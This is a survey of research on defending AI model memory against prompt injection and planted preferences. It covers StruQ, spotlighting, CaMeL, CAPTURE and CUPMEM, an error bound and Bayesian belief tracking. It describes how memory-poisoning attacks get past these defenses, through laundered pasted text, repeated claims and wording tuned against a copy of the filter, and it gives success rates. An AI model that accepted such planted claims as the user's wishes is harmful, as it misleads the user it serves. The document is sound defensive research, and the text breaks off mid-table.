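*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts instructions and outside text in separate parts of the input. Software removes anything in the outside text that imitates the divider, and the researchers trained the model to ignore instructions in that text. Handwritten attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time. The strongest automated attack, which uses the model's gradients to search for effective wording, still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

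Spotlighting changes the text without changing the model. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) replaced every space in a document with a special character, or encoded the whole document, and told the model not to obey anything marked this way. On GPT models from 2023 and earlier, this cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. The attacks were simple, telling the model to reply with a single keyword. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a similar method worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger the model, which suggests the model wasn't mainly using the marks to tell where the text came from.

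CaMeL, as Karunanidhi describes it, separates the steps of a task from the data they handle and attaches limits to each piece of data. If a user asks for a summary of the README, the file can supply words for the summary but can't add a step to the task.

These methods protect better against a README that contains instructions than against one that contains a false statement, such as "The user prefers short summaries with no code." A model can ignore every instruction in the file and still believe that statement. Karunanidhi points out that CaMeL's limits on the steps of a task don't address this attack, because it doesn't interfere with those steps.

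*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds that CaMeL and similar systems protect the current prompt or action, and weren't designed to keep a source label attached after the assistant rewrites text into a memory. In the paper's tests on tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, the memory writer had no instruction to track sources. At least 95.8% of the time, it presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something confirmed.

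Tools that scan text for injected instructions have the same weakness. Dash and colleagues tested four of these tools, which caught between 23% and 68% of memory-poisoning inputs. The four did not include StruQ, spotlighting or CaMeL. The best of them caught 84.4% of attacks that contained an explicit command or a similar pattern, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary information. The screening system in Karunanidhi's experiment stopped none of the 360 false statements.

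### A lower bound on the errors

The bound that Hossain and colleagues prove covers every rule an assistant could use to combine recency and source, including rules that decide partly at random. For example, an assistant might accept a document only if the stored note is over a year old, or accept the user's own messages at once and everything else half the time.

Let *x* stand for one combination of recency and source, such as "a fetched document, 30 days after the last confirmation". Three quantities matter for each combination:

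- *G*(*x*) is the share of genuine changes that arrive with it.
- *P*(*x*) is the share of planted claims that arrive with it.
- *A*(*x*) is the probability that the rule accepts a claim that arrives with it.

Adding up over all combinations gives the two error rates:

- False acceptance = Σ *A*(*x*) *P*(*x*)
- False rejection = 1 − Σ *A*(*x*) *G*(*x*)

Their sum is therefore

1 − Σ *A*(*x*) [*G*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)].

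To make this as small as possible, the rule should always accept combinations that are more common among genuine changes, where *G*(*x*) is larger than *P*(*x*), and never accept any others. The most it can subtract from 1 is the total of *G*(*x*) − *P*(*x*) over the combinations it accepts.

That total is the total variation distance between genuine and planted claims, *D*. In words, it is the largest possible gap between the share of genuine changes and the share of planted claims that a rule accepts. In symbols,

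*D* = ½ Σ |*G*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)|.

The half is there because *G* and *P* each add up to 1. Wherever genuine changes are more common, planted claims must be more common elsewhere by the same total amount, so the sum counts the gap twice. The result is

false acceptance + false rejection ≥ 1 − *D*.

If the two kinds of claim never share a combination, *D* is 1 and a rule could in principle make no errors. If each combination is equally likely for both kinds, *D* is 0 and no rule can do better than ignoring the evidence.

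### A worked example

Suppose the assistant reads only the source. Of genuine changes, 80% arrive through the user's channel and 20% in documents. Of planted claims, 40% arrive through the user's channel, because users paste them in, and 60% in documents. The distance is ½ (|0.8 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.6|) = 0.4, so the errors must add up to at least 0.6. Checking the four rules that don't involve chance confirms this:

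| What the rule accepts | False acceptance | False rejection | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the user's channel | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Only documents | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Now suppose the attacker gets more users to paste planted text, until 80% of planted claims arrive through the user's channel and 20% in documents. The distance drops to 0, and the errors add up to at least 1. The rule that accepts only the user's channel still rejects 20% of genuine changes but now accepts 80% of planted claims.

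A real attacker may not be able to match the pattern so exactly. Hossain and colleagues assume the attacker can choose the timing, the wording and which compromised document or tool to use, but can't write messages as the user. For the worst case, they replace *D* with the smallest distance such an attacker could reach, but they don't estimate this distance.

The bound also weights the two error rates equally, however rare attacks are. If only one contradiction in 100 were planted in the first version of the example, accepting everything would be wrong 1% of the time, compared with 20.2% for accepting only the user's channel, almost always because it rejected a genuine change. A filter would still be worth having if one planted claim could do far more harm than many ignored changes.

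### The bound on simulated conversations

The error rates from the main CAPTURE tests can't be used directly in this formula, because the genuine changes and planted claims came from different sets of conversations. Hossain and colleagues therefore built 480 pairs of conversations, one with a planted claim and one with a genuine change, matched by topic, type of stored note and the turn at which the claim or change appears. They sorted the claims into eight ranges of recency and four sources: the user's channel, tool output, retrieved documents and shared files.

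The distance was 0.3354 (95% confidence interval 0.298 to 0.371), so the false acceptance and false rejection rates had to add up to at least 0.6646. The rule that accepts only the user's channel reached this minimum, with a false acceptance rate of 0.2083 and a false rejection rate of 0.4563.

So on this sample, no other rule based on those sources and ranges of recency could have had a lower sum. The source rule doesn't use recency, so recency added nothing here to what the source already showed. That may not hold elsewhere. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, the results were also compatible with a gap of up to 0.037 between the rule and the bound. The distance is also approximate, because grouping recency into ranges tends to lower it and a limited sample tends to raise it.

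The matched pairs are harder than the main test, where the answers failed to follow 25.9% of genuine changes under the same rule. They also contain the behaviour of only one simulated attacker, and recency and source could be less useful against a better imitator.

### Where the source rule fails

Breaking the main test down by route shows which attacks get past the source rule. The figures are the share of planting attempts that altered an answer:

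| Route | Trust the newest statement | Trust only the user's channel | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in documents and tool results | 56.8% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Poisoned summaries | 48.7% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Laundered claims | 49.2% | 43.6% | 17.5% |

The source rule does slightly better than CAPTURE against documents, despite being far simpler. It would be a strong defence if users never pasted anything, though it would still reject many genuine changes. Against laundered claims, it is barely better than trusting the newest statement, because pasted text carries the label the rule accepts.

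CAPTURE also uses the source label, but weighs it together with the claim's content and the conversation history. It still depends heavily on the label. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, the overall success rate of planting attempts rose by 14 percentage points.

### What the history adds

An assistant's log of past conversations contains much more than timestamps and source labels. Suppose two users each paste in a request for short answers, 30 days after last confirming that they like detail. In that time, one has mentioned a new job as a manager and cut off several long explanations. The other asked for a longer explanation the day before the request. An assistant that uses only recency and source has to treat the two requests the same way, but one that uses the history can accept the first and doubt the second.

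If the attacker's behaviour is fixed, the best possible rule that uses the full history does at least as well as the best one that uses only recency and source, because it can ignore the rest of the history. A poorly trained model could still misread a long history and do worse than a simple filter.

The history reduces errors only if it changes some decisions. Among claims with the same recency and source, if every history points towards a genuine change, some strongly and some weakly, the best rule accepts all the claims with or without the history. The history helps when some histories point towards a genuine change and others towards a planted claim.

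Hossain and colleagues tested for this in the matched pairs. After correcting for the number of tests, they found histories pointing both ways in 12 of the 32 combinations of recency and source. They used a trained classifier to judge which way each history pointed, so the result depends partly on how good that classifier was.

A classifier of the same design also gives a rough estimate of how much the history helps. On pairs held out for the final test, it averaged 83.5% accuracy across genuine and planted claims, so its error rates on the two kinds of claim add up to 0.33. At the lower end of its confidence range, 80.7%, they would add up to about 0.39. Both totals are well below the 0.66 that recency and source allow, but the researchers warn that the 0.66 comes from a different method, so the difference isn't a precise measure of the gain.

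The gain from using the history is less certain if the attacker adapts. Even if the history helps against every fixed attack, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it helps against the best possible attack, because an attacker can also try to imitate a convincing history. In one test, an attacker used a copy of CAPTURE to search for wording that it would accept. The attack's success rate rose from 11.5% to 24.7% against CAPTURE, but only from 20.0% to 22.1% against the source rule. The source rule was less affected because it depends only on the source label, which the attack kept fixed along with the timing.

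### Could a better source label solve the problem?

The bound of 0.66 applies only to rules that use recency and those four source labels. A third feature, such as who wrote the text, could lower it. Hossain and colleagues describe their user label as coarse because it covers both text that users type and text they paste.

A chat program could record whether users typed or pasted their text. In the worked example, suppose users typed 70 of every 100 genuine changes, pasted 10 and put 20 in documents. Of every 100 planted claims, suppose users pasted 40 and 60 came in documents. The distance would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and the lowest possible sum of errors would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. These numbers are invented, but they show that part of the source rule's weakness comes from a label that combines typed and pasted text, rather than from using sources.

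The label would also have to survive when the assistant condenses the text into notes, because sources are easily lost at that step. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that each memory's origin should determine its authority. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches a signed record to every memory, showing where it came from and which earlier memories it derives from. Xu and colleagues have the platform keep the labels instead of the language model, and they give each claim in a summary no more authority than its least trusted source.

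In Singh's simulation, attack success went from 0% back to 100% when the attacker's claims passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's rating. It returned to 0% when the claims kept the rating of their original source. Singh assumed the labels were correct and didn't build the tracking system, which would be the difficult part.

Whether text was typed or pasted is also an unreliable sign of whether a preference is genuine or planted. Many people draft a message in another program and paste it in, so a rule that rejected pasted text would ignore some of what they wrote themselves. The requests that companies hide in "Summarize with AI" links are neither typed nor pasted and would need their own label. Some users paste in a stranger's instructions because they want the assistant to follow them, so even a perfect record of who wrote the text wouldn't show whether a preference is genuine.

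## How can an assistant keep a running belief about what a user wants?

An assistant can keep a running belief by storing a probability for each thing the user might want and revising those probabilities with every message. Recency and source then count as evidence, alongside the setting and the user's wording and earlier behaviour. The standard tool is the Bayes filter. Nobody can run one exactly over ordinary conversation, because users might want too many things and have too many ways to say them, so existing systems approximate it or borrow its structure. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used its formula to guide the design of HabitusMem, but the system computes no probabilities.

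### The Bayes filter

A Bayes filter alternates between two steps. It first predicts how the user state may have moved since the last message, then weighs the new message by how well each possible state explains it. If *s* is a user state and *o*ₜ is the message at time *t*, the new belief is

*b*ₜ(*s*) ∝ *P*(*o*ₜ | *s*) × Σ *P*(*s* | *s*′) *b*ₜ₋₁(*s*′).

On the right, *b*ₜ₋₁(*s*′) is the old probability that the user was in state *s*′, and *P*(*s* | *s*′) is the probability that the user has since moved from *s*′ to *s*. Multiplying these two and adding up the products over all the old states gives the prediction. The likelihood, *P*(*o*ₜ | *s*), is how probable the message would be if the user were in state *s*. The sign ∝ means the assistant still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

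The prediction step makes old notes less certain, so the filter takes recency into account without a separate rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is 95% sure its user generally prefers detailed answers to short ones, and that each week there is a 2% chance of a switch in either direction. After ten weeks without a message, its confidence has dropped to 80%. The user then asks for a short answer. Say this request has a probability of 0.6 if the user now generally prefers short answers, and 0.1 if not. The request raises the probability that the user generally prefers short answers from 20% to 60%. Before the ten-week gap, the same request would have raised it only from 5% to 24%.

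### Three requests for short answers

The same arithmetic applies to the user from week six, whose assistant has recorded a liking for detailed explanations. Suppose the first request for short answers arrives near a stand-up, and two more arrive later in other settings, such as a design review and a question about a bug. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| Explanation | Before | Likelihood near a stand-up | Likelihood elsewhere | After first request | After second | After third |
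|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Context shift | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Joke or noise | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Planted | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

After each request, the assistant multiplies the current probability of each explanation by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. A lasting change has a starting probability of 0.15 and a likelihood of 0.3 for the first request, so its product is 0.045. The four products add up to 0.395, so the new probability is 0.045 / 0.395, or 0.11. Although the request contradicts the stored note, it lowers the probability of a lasting change from 0.15 to 0.11, because a wish for brevity in stand-ups explains the request better.

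To compare two explanations, the assistant needs only the ratio of their likelihoods. The odds of a lasting change against a context shift start at 1 to 3. The first request halves them to 1 to 6, and each of the next two multiplies them by four, so they end at 8 to 3. If all three requests had come near stand-ups, the probability of a lasting change would have dropped to 0.04 and that of a context shift risen to 0.91. Repeated requests favour a lasting change only when they come in settings where a context shift wouldn't predict them.

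The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the assistant started with a probability of 0.05 for a lasting change and 0.55 for a context shift, the same three requests would raise the probability of a lasting change to only 0.41. To set these starting values, an assistant would need to know what share of contradictory statements reflect a lasting change, but the HorizonBench survey gives only a rough rate of change after planned events.

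The example also assumes that a single explanation covers all three requests, so the prediction step leaves the probabilities unchanged. In practice, a user could become a manager in the same week that the assistant reads a poisoned README. The list of explanations may also be incomplete. If the user's partner has borrowed the laptop and likes short answers, none of the four is right, but their probabilities will still add up to 1.

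### When an attacker can repeat the claim

Over the three requests, the probability of a planted claim falls from 0.20 to 0.005. This drop depends on treating the requests as independent. The filter gives a planted request a 10% chance of appearing each time, so under that assumption three in a row have a probability of one in a thousand.

If an attacker plants a request in a README that the assistant reads at the start of every task, the first appearance of the request almost guarantees the next two. Suppose the first planted request has a likelihood of 0.1 and each repeat has a likelihood of 0.9. Given planting, three requests are then 81 times as probable as they would be if they were independent. The probability of planting should end at 0.29 instead of 0.005, and that of a lasting change at 0.51 instead of 0.71. An assistant that keeps the independence assumption will become more confident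 with every repetition.

The natural remedy is to count copies of a sentence as one piece of evidence. This works when the assistant can recognize the copies, but an attacker can reword each one, and a laundered claim can no longer be traced to the file. Honest messages can also depend on each other. For example, three complaints about long answers in the ten minutes after a bad meeting are closer to one observation than to three.

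Hossain and colleagues found this weakness in their own system, CAPTURE. Of the successful attempts to plant memories, 21% involved repeatedly asserting a small shift over many turns. They don't claim to have solved the problem.

### Where the likelihoods come from

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how probable a message would be under each explanation, since a real assistant can't look this up. It keeps five competing plain-language descriptions of the user, such as a preference for concise implementation details, and gives each a weight.

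The evidence is the user's choice among several possible replies. For each description, a language model scores how well each reply would suit a user who fits it. A fixed formula then gives the probability that such a user would choose reply *i* as exp(*U*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*U*ⱼ), where *U*ᵢ is the reply's score. HyperTrace multiplies each description's weight by the probability of the user's actual choice under that description, which is the weighing step of the Bayes filter. It skips turns that carry little evidence, such as greetings and typing errors. When a few descriptions hold most of the weight, it drops weak ones, merges near-duplicates and adds new candidates in their place.

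Shen and colleagues tested how well the system predicted a user's next choice after 20 turns, with 50 users from each of two datasets. On PRISM, which contains real people's choices, it was right 61.4% of the time, against 54.4% for the best comparison method. On the simulated users of PersonaMem-v2, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%. The weights only rank the five descriptions against each other, so a description with a high weight can still be wrong.

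A choice between replies is harder to plant than a sentence, because the user has to make it. But most conversations with an assistant don't offer such choices, and HyperTrace can give a single session a great deal of influence over its long-term memory. At the end of a session, it mixes the new weights with the old ones, and the share of the new ones is

*α* = (1 − e⁻ⁿ) × √(1 − *H*).

Here *n* is the number of usable turns, and *H* measures how evenly the weight is spread, from 0 when one description has all the weight to 1 when all five have equal weight. If three usable turns leave all the weight on one description, *α* = 0.95 and the old weights keep only 5% of their influence. HyperTrace stores its descriptions by topic, so a session about stand-ups should have little effect on other topics.

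*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a related design that models how the user's condition changes over time and stores concrete facts and preferences in a separate memory.

Some systems detect changes without weighing competing explanations for them. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) describes a system that tracks five features of a conversation, including tone, formality and reply length. For each feature, it computes one average over the last few turns and another over the whole history that gives older turns progressively less weight. When the two averages differ by much more than their normal variation, the system can flag a change and rewrite its instructions to the model.

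Comparing the averages takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but a gap between them shows only that recent turns are unusual. The accountant who wants brief answers in tax season would produce the same gap as someone whose preference had changed permanently. Sun and colleagues also measure length and information density from the assistant's own replies. An assistant that already writes at length would therefore treat its own replies as evidence that the user likes long answers, even if the user doesn't.

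### Detecting a change

Statisticians have a more principled way to find breaks in a series of observations. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), Adams and MacKay estimate the run length, which is the number of observations since the process behind the data last changed. Fearnhead and Liu independently developed the same approach that year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

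With each new observation, a run either grows by one or ends, which sets the run length back to zero. The hazard, *H*, is the chance that it ends, before looking at the data. It can depend on how long the run has lasted, or stay constant if a change is equally likely at any time. For every possible run length, the algorithm also computes π, the probability that the data from that run alone would have given to the new observation. It then updates the probabilities:

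- The run continues with probability proportional to its old probability × π × (1 − *H*).
- The probability that a run has just ended is proportional to the sum of old probability × π × *H* over all run lengths.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user who likes detail has accepted detailed answers 30 times in a row, and that preferences change once every 50 requests on average, so *H* is 0.02. Within a run, let the chance of a request for brevity be the number of such requests so far plus 1, divided by the run length plus 2. That chance is 1/32 for the old run and 1/2 for a new run with no data yet. When the user asks for a short answer, the probability of a recent change rises from 0.02 to 0.25. A second request raises it to 0.79 and a third to 0.97.

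The filter with four explanations assigned a probability of only 0.71 to a lasting change after three requests. The changepoint method gives a higher probability partly because it includes no other explanation for the requests. It would reach 0.97 if all three came near stand-ups, or if the README supplied all three. It estimates whether the process behind the data has changed, not who wrote the data.

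That was not a drawback in the original applications, because none of the data contained text written to mislead the algorithm. Adams and MacKay ran it on measurements from drilling a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of coal mine disasters between 1851 and 1962.

The method makes two further assumptions that fit users badly. It assumes that observations within a run are independent draws, so repeated planted claims mislead it as they mislead the simple filter. It also assumes that the process after a change is unrelated to the one before it. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) calls this version of the method a "prior reset", because each new run begins from the original starting assumptions. The accountant's assistant would have to relearn the preference for brief answers every tax season.

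### How CAPTURE reads a message

CAPTURE, from September 2026, replaces hand-set probabilities with a trained component called the gate. Hossain and colleagues describe the gate as a learned alternative to changepoint detection that must also decide whether the user wrote the evidence.

A message first goes to an extractor, a language model with three billion parameters. It either records nothing or fills in six fields: the claim, its direction, its scope, its timescale, a confidence level and the source. For the request made near a stand-up, the extractor might record "short summaries, no code" as the claim, stand-ups as the scope, "situational" as the timescale and the user's own channel as the source.

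On held-out conversations, the extractor found 84% of the claims, and 88% of the claims it recorded were real. It got the direction right 91% of the time, the scope 82% and the timescale 79%. Scope and timescale are the fields that separate a lasting change from a context shift, so the gate sometimes works from wrong input.

The gate holds its belief as a list of 256 numbers, *h*, that have no individual meaning. Between messages, the list changes according to a differential equation,

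d*h*/d*t* = *f*(*h*),

where *f* is a small neural network that sets how fast each number moves, given the current values of all of them. This plays the part of the prediction step. The content of the last message doesn't enter the equation again, and neither does the date, so the only thing that matters is how long the silence lasts. A user might send forty messages in an afternoon and then nothing for nine days. An ordinary recurrent network, which updates once per message, would treat the nine days like the pause between two messages in the afternoon.

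When a message arrives, a second network blends it into the list. This blending serves as the weighing step. The gate then uses the result and the extractor's six fields to compute a probability for each of CAPTURE's six actions: keep, add, narrow, revise, quarantine or ask. It takes the most probable action, but if the probabilities are too evenly spread, it asks the user.

These networks don't have to follow Bayes' rule. Hossain and colleagues trained the gate on simulated conversations, using correct actions supplied by the program that generated them. Unlike a filter with fixed likelihoods, the gate could therefore learn that repeated claims are sometimes suspicious, but only if the training conversations include attacks that repeat claims.

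The gate chose the right action between 68% and 82% of the time, depending on the action. It revised a preference outright in 9% of the cases where it should have narrowed it, and narrowed a preference in 10% of the cases where it should have revised it. Of the claims it should have quarantined, it let 10% into ordinary memory by adding, narrowing or revising a preference.

### Three layers that fade at different speeds

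CAPTURE stores its notes in three layers, which match the three parts of the user state. A note loses confidence from the day the user last confirmed it, by a factor of exp(−γ*t*) after *t* days. The rate γ depends on the layer:

| Layer | Rate per day | Left after nine days | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable values | 0.01 | 91% | 69 days |
| Contextual preferences | 0.1 | 41% | 7 days |
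| Session goals | 0.5 | 1% | 1.4 days |

The note's current confidence is the product of three numbers: this factor, the note's confidence when CAPTURE wrote it, and a number between 0 and 1 that the gate computes from its current belief. A note about a passing wish from nine days ago has almost no confidence left, while a note about a general liking for technical depth has lost very little.

Hossain and colleagues picked the three rates by trying several combinations on development data. When the rates were learned during training instead, all three converged on about 0.08, and the share of genuine changes reflected in the answers fell by 3.1 points. At 0.08, every note would keep 49% of its confidence after nine days, whatever its layer. The separation into fast and slow layers therefore came from the researchers' choice of rates.

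Confidence seems to decay too fast for an assistant that someone uses for years. A nut allergy that a user mentions once in January would have about 4% of its confidence left in December, even in the stable layer. The accountant's preference for brief answers, stored as a contextual preference, would have practically none after nine months. But low confidence doesn't delete a note. When CAPTURE scores notes for retrieval, confidence makes up 20% of the score and similarity to the current message makes up 55%, so a question about peanut sauce could still bring back the allergy.

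The simulated conversations were too short to reveal such problems. They have at most 20 turns, typically eight hours apart and never more than 14 days apart, so most probably cover a few days or weeks.

### Overwriting and quarantine

CAPTURE replaces a note in the stable layer only after two messages from the user's channel in separate sessions, or three within one session, and the gate must have a confidence of at least 0.80 in each message. Giving more weight to messages from separate sessions makes sense, because messages from the same session are more likely to share a passing cause, such as a bad mood or a deadline.

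Under this rule, one request from the new manager can't erase the general preference for detail, but repeating it in another session could. The drawback is a delay in adapting when a user's preference has really changed but the user says so only once. The rule also relies on the source label, which counts pasted text as the user's own. Someone who pastes a poisoned passage into two sessions could therefore meet the requirement without ever wanting short answers, if the gate misclassifies the passage both times.

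Quarantined claims fade at a rate of 0.135 a day, which leaves 15% after 14 days. CAPTURE then moves the claim to a log that it never uses for answers, and only an explicit correction by the user can bring it back.

A claim can leave quarantine earlier only if another message with the same scope and nearly the same meaning supports it. The gate must rate that message as authentic with at least 0.70 confidence. The supporting message also can't be in quarantine, so that two suspicious claims can't be used to confirm each other.

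In 58% of the planting attempts that CAPTURE blocked, it quarantined the claim, found no support and let it expire. But an attacker who returns within two weeks gets another chance, and if a user states a new preference just before a three-week holiday, CAPTURE may drop it before they return. The test conversations contain few such cases because none had a gap longer than 14 days.

### What each part contributes

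Hossain and colleagues removed one part of CAPTURE at a time and repeated their tests. Regret again measures how far the answers fall short of those a fully informed assistant would give, so lower is better.

| Version | Genuine changes followed | Planting attempts that altered an answer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 83.5% | 11.5% | 0.27 |
| Without the gate | 81.0% | 33.5% | 0.42 |
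| Without source labels | 79.5% | 25.5% | 0.33 |
| Without separate timescales | 78.1% | 14.8% | 0.32 |
| Without continuous time | 81.7% | 13.6% | 0.29 |

The gate provides most of CAPTURE's protection against planted memories. Without it, CAPTURE does about as badly as StateMem, where 34.8% of planting attempts altered an answer. The source label contributes the second most. The gate uses the source label, so their effects overlap.

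Separate timescales make stable notes harder to overwrite, yet they help more with genuine changes than with security. Removing them lowers the score for genuine changes by 5.4 points, the largest drop in that column. This may be because a single timescale gives a session goal the same weight as a stable value, so a wish from last Tuesday can override what the user has wanted for months.

The differential equation contributes least. A simpler method, an ordinary recurrent gate with the time since the last message as an extra input, recovered about 55% of the advantage in how often a judge preferred CAPTURE's answers to unpersonalized ones. The researchers treat continuous time as a helpful starting assumption, not a requirement.

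They also trained a small Transformer, the standard architecture behind language models, on the same labels and history, but without the equation or the layers. It came within 1.4 points of CAPTURE on genuine changes and 4.4 points on planting attempts. Most of CAPTURE's advantage over simple policies therefore seems to come from learning from labelled examples of all six actions. That is encouraging for developers who want a simpler design, but such labels are easy to produce only in a simulation, where the reason for each user statement is known.

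### CUPMEM: revising linked notes

CAPTURE checks for support before accepting a claim. CUPMEM, the prototype by Chao and colleagues, handles how an accepted fact affects the rest of the assistant's memory. When it stores a message about a broken leg, it searches for notes that the injury undermines, such as one about cycling to work, before anyone asks a question that depends on them.

Its memory has a fixed layout of ten domains, such as health and mobility, divided into 33 slots. Some slots normally hold one value, like the user's home city, and others can hold several at once, like financial constraints. When the user reports the broken leg, CUPMEM goes through four steps:

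1. It extracts the new state, a leg injury, and assigns it to the health domain.
2. It compares the injury with existing notes in that domain, then adds it as a new note, refines or replaces an old one, or does nothing.
3. It searches for older notes that the injury might undermine. The search covers the health domain, other domains that common sense connects with it, such as routine and transport, and a limited number of notes from everywhere else.
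4. A language model judges each note it finds and keeps it, marks it as stale, replaces it or marks the current state as unknown.

The last option suits the cyclist because the assistant can infer that cycling is no longer a safe assumption, but not whether the user now takes the bus or works from home. Stale notes remain in an archive. When answering a question, CUPMEM treats only active notes as current and rejects any premise that rests on a stale one.

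CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall on STALE, but its results varied widely by kind of question. It passed 78% of loaded questions about direct conflicts and 75% of those about knock-on conflicts, while its underlying model, GPT-4o mini, passed none on its own. On open requests, it passed 32% for direct conflicts and 43% for knock-on conflicts, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the full history. A loaded question names the outdated assumption, which gives CUPMEM something to check, whereas a request for a commute plan leaves it to work out which notes matter. The extra work brings CUPMEM's cost to about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

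CUPMEM keeps no running probabilities, so a single message can lead it to mark a note as stale. That suits STALE, where the second message always signals a change. It would work less well in everyday use, where a message about finding a scorpion in a boot on holiday could be enough for CUPMEM to mark the note about living in Portland as stale. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that STALE doesn't cover gradual or repeated changes, and that CUPMEM's fixed layout limits it to the kinds of facts it has slots for.

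CUPMEM also doesn't check whether the user wrote the evidence. A planted sentence about a broken leg would retire the note about cycling just as a true one would. CAPTURE's gate might stop the planted sentence, but CAPTURE also tends to miss indirect signals like the cyclist's.

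## When should the assistant ask the user?

Asking the user gives the assistant new evidence, whereas every rule discussed so far relies on evidence it already has. A user who pasted in a request without reading it would probably answer a question about it differently from one who agreed with it, even if their logs were identical. The lower bound on errors for rules that use recency and source therefore doesn't apply to an assistant that asks. But questions interrupt people, and the answers can be wrong, so the assistant needs a way to judge when asking is worthwhile.

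### When a question is worth its cost

Hossain and colleagues derive a condition for when the assistant should ask the user. Let *q* be the probability that a claim is planted. If the assistant accepts the claim, it is wrong with probability *q*, and if it rejects the claim, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. The lowest error probability it can achieve without asking is *e*, the smaller of the two.

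Asking has a fixed cost, *κ*, measured on a scale where a wrong decision costs 1. The answer is wrong with probability *ε*, whether the claim is planted or genuine. An assistant that asks and then follows the answer has an expected loss of *κ* + *ε*, so it should ask when

*e* > *κ* + *ε*.

Suppose ten interruptions are as bad as one wrong decision, so *κ* is 0.10, and 8% of answers are wrong, so *ε* is 0.08. The threshold, *κ* + *ε*, is then 0.18. If there is a 30% chance that the claim is planted, accepting it has an expected loss of 0.30, which is above the threshold, so the assistant should ask. Without asking, it should accept the claim if the chance is 10% and reject it if the chance is 90%. If *κ* + *ε* is 0.5 or more, asking never helps, because *e* can't exceed 0.5.

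The condition treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose instead that storing a planted claim does ten times as much harm as ignoring a genuine change, as it might if the claim were about where to send invoices. If there is a 5% chance that the claim was planted, accepting it has an expected loss of 0.50 and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.95. Asking has an expected loss of about 0.22, of which 0.10 is for the question itself and about 0.12 is for wrong answers, so it is the best choice even though the assistant is 95% sure the claim is genuine.

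Hossain and colleagues caution that their theorem largely assumes its conclusion, because it assumes that answers are accurate and that an attacker can't tamper with them. They take it to show that asking the user changes what the assistant can achieve, not that real answers are reliable.

Their measurements give a rough idea of the benefit of asking. In simulated conversations, delaying an answer by one turn lowered response quality by 0.094, and 8% of the answers to questions were wrong, for a combined loss of 0.174. On the matched pairs, the best rule using only recency and source is wrong about 33% of the time, so asking every time would seem much better than using that rule. But the classifier that read the whole history was wrong only 16.5% of the time, so an assistant that can use the history gains only by choosing when to ask. These comparisons are loose because the researchers haven't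 shown that a loss of 0.094 in response quality is on the same scale as a wrong decision.

### How CAPTURE decides

CAPTURE uses an entropy threshold instead of applying the condition directly. It asks the user when the entropy of its six action probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*, exceeds 1.24 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and 1.79 nats when all six are equally likely. Hossain and colleagues chose the threshold on development data so that CAPTURE would ask at most once in twelve turns.

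With this threshold, CAPTURE can fail to ask even when it is very uncertain. If it gave equal probability to revising a preference and quarantining the claim, it would have a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, but the entropy would be only 0.69 nats, so it wouldn't ask. Three equally likely actions would give 1.10 nats, which is still too low to trigger a question. Four actions with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10% would give 1.28 nats and trigger one, even if the actions differ little in their consequences.

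On the test conversations, CAPTURE asked the user a question on 7.8% of turns. According to the labels, 79% of its questions were needed (precision 0.79), and it asked in 70% of the cases where it should have (recall 0.70). When Hossain and colleagues removed its ability to ask, the share of planting attempts that succeeded rose by 5.0 points to 16.5%, and the share of genuine changes reflected in its answers fell by 3.6 points to 79.9%.

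StateMem, the simpler memory that replaces any note that a new claim contradicts, gained less from asking. With the same limit on questions, its poisoning rate fell from 34.8% to 30.5%, and it followed 82.4% of genuine changes, up from 81.5%. It asked about as often as CAPTURE, but its recall was only 0.47 and its precision only 0.56, meaning that nearly half of its questions were unnecessary.

In the main test, the answers to these questions came from the simulated user's true state. In the replay of 40 participants' histories, they came from labels the participants had already given, which were treated as perfect answers. No real person answered any of the questions, so the gains depend on how real users would respond.

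### Choosing a question

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an agent that uses software tools to compare possible clarifying questions. A request such as "cancel my subscription", for example, could refer to several services. The agent scores each question by how much the answer should raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, minus a penalty that grows each time it returns to the same topic. It stops asking when no question scores high enough. On ambiguous tasks with simulated users, the agent covered 7 to 39% more of what the user wanted than other methods did, with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

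The same calculation works for the user in week six. After the first request for short answers, the invented probabilities from the Bayes filter example were 0.11 for a lasting change, 0.68 for a context shift, 0.15 for a joke and 0.05 for a planted claim. If the user answers accurately, four possible questions have these values (calculated before rounding):

| Question | Expected probability of the top explanation | Value |
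|---|---|---|
| Did you write this? | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Is this a permanent change? | 0.80 | 0.11 |
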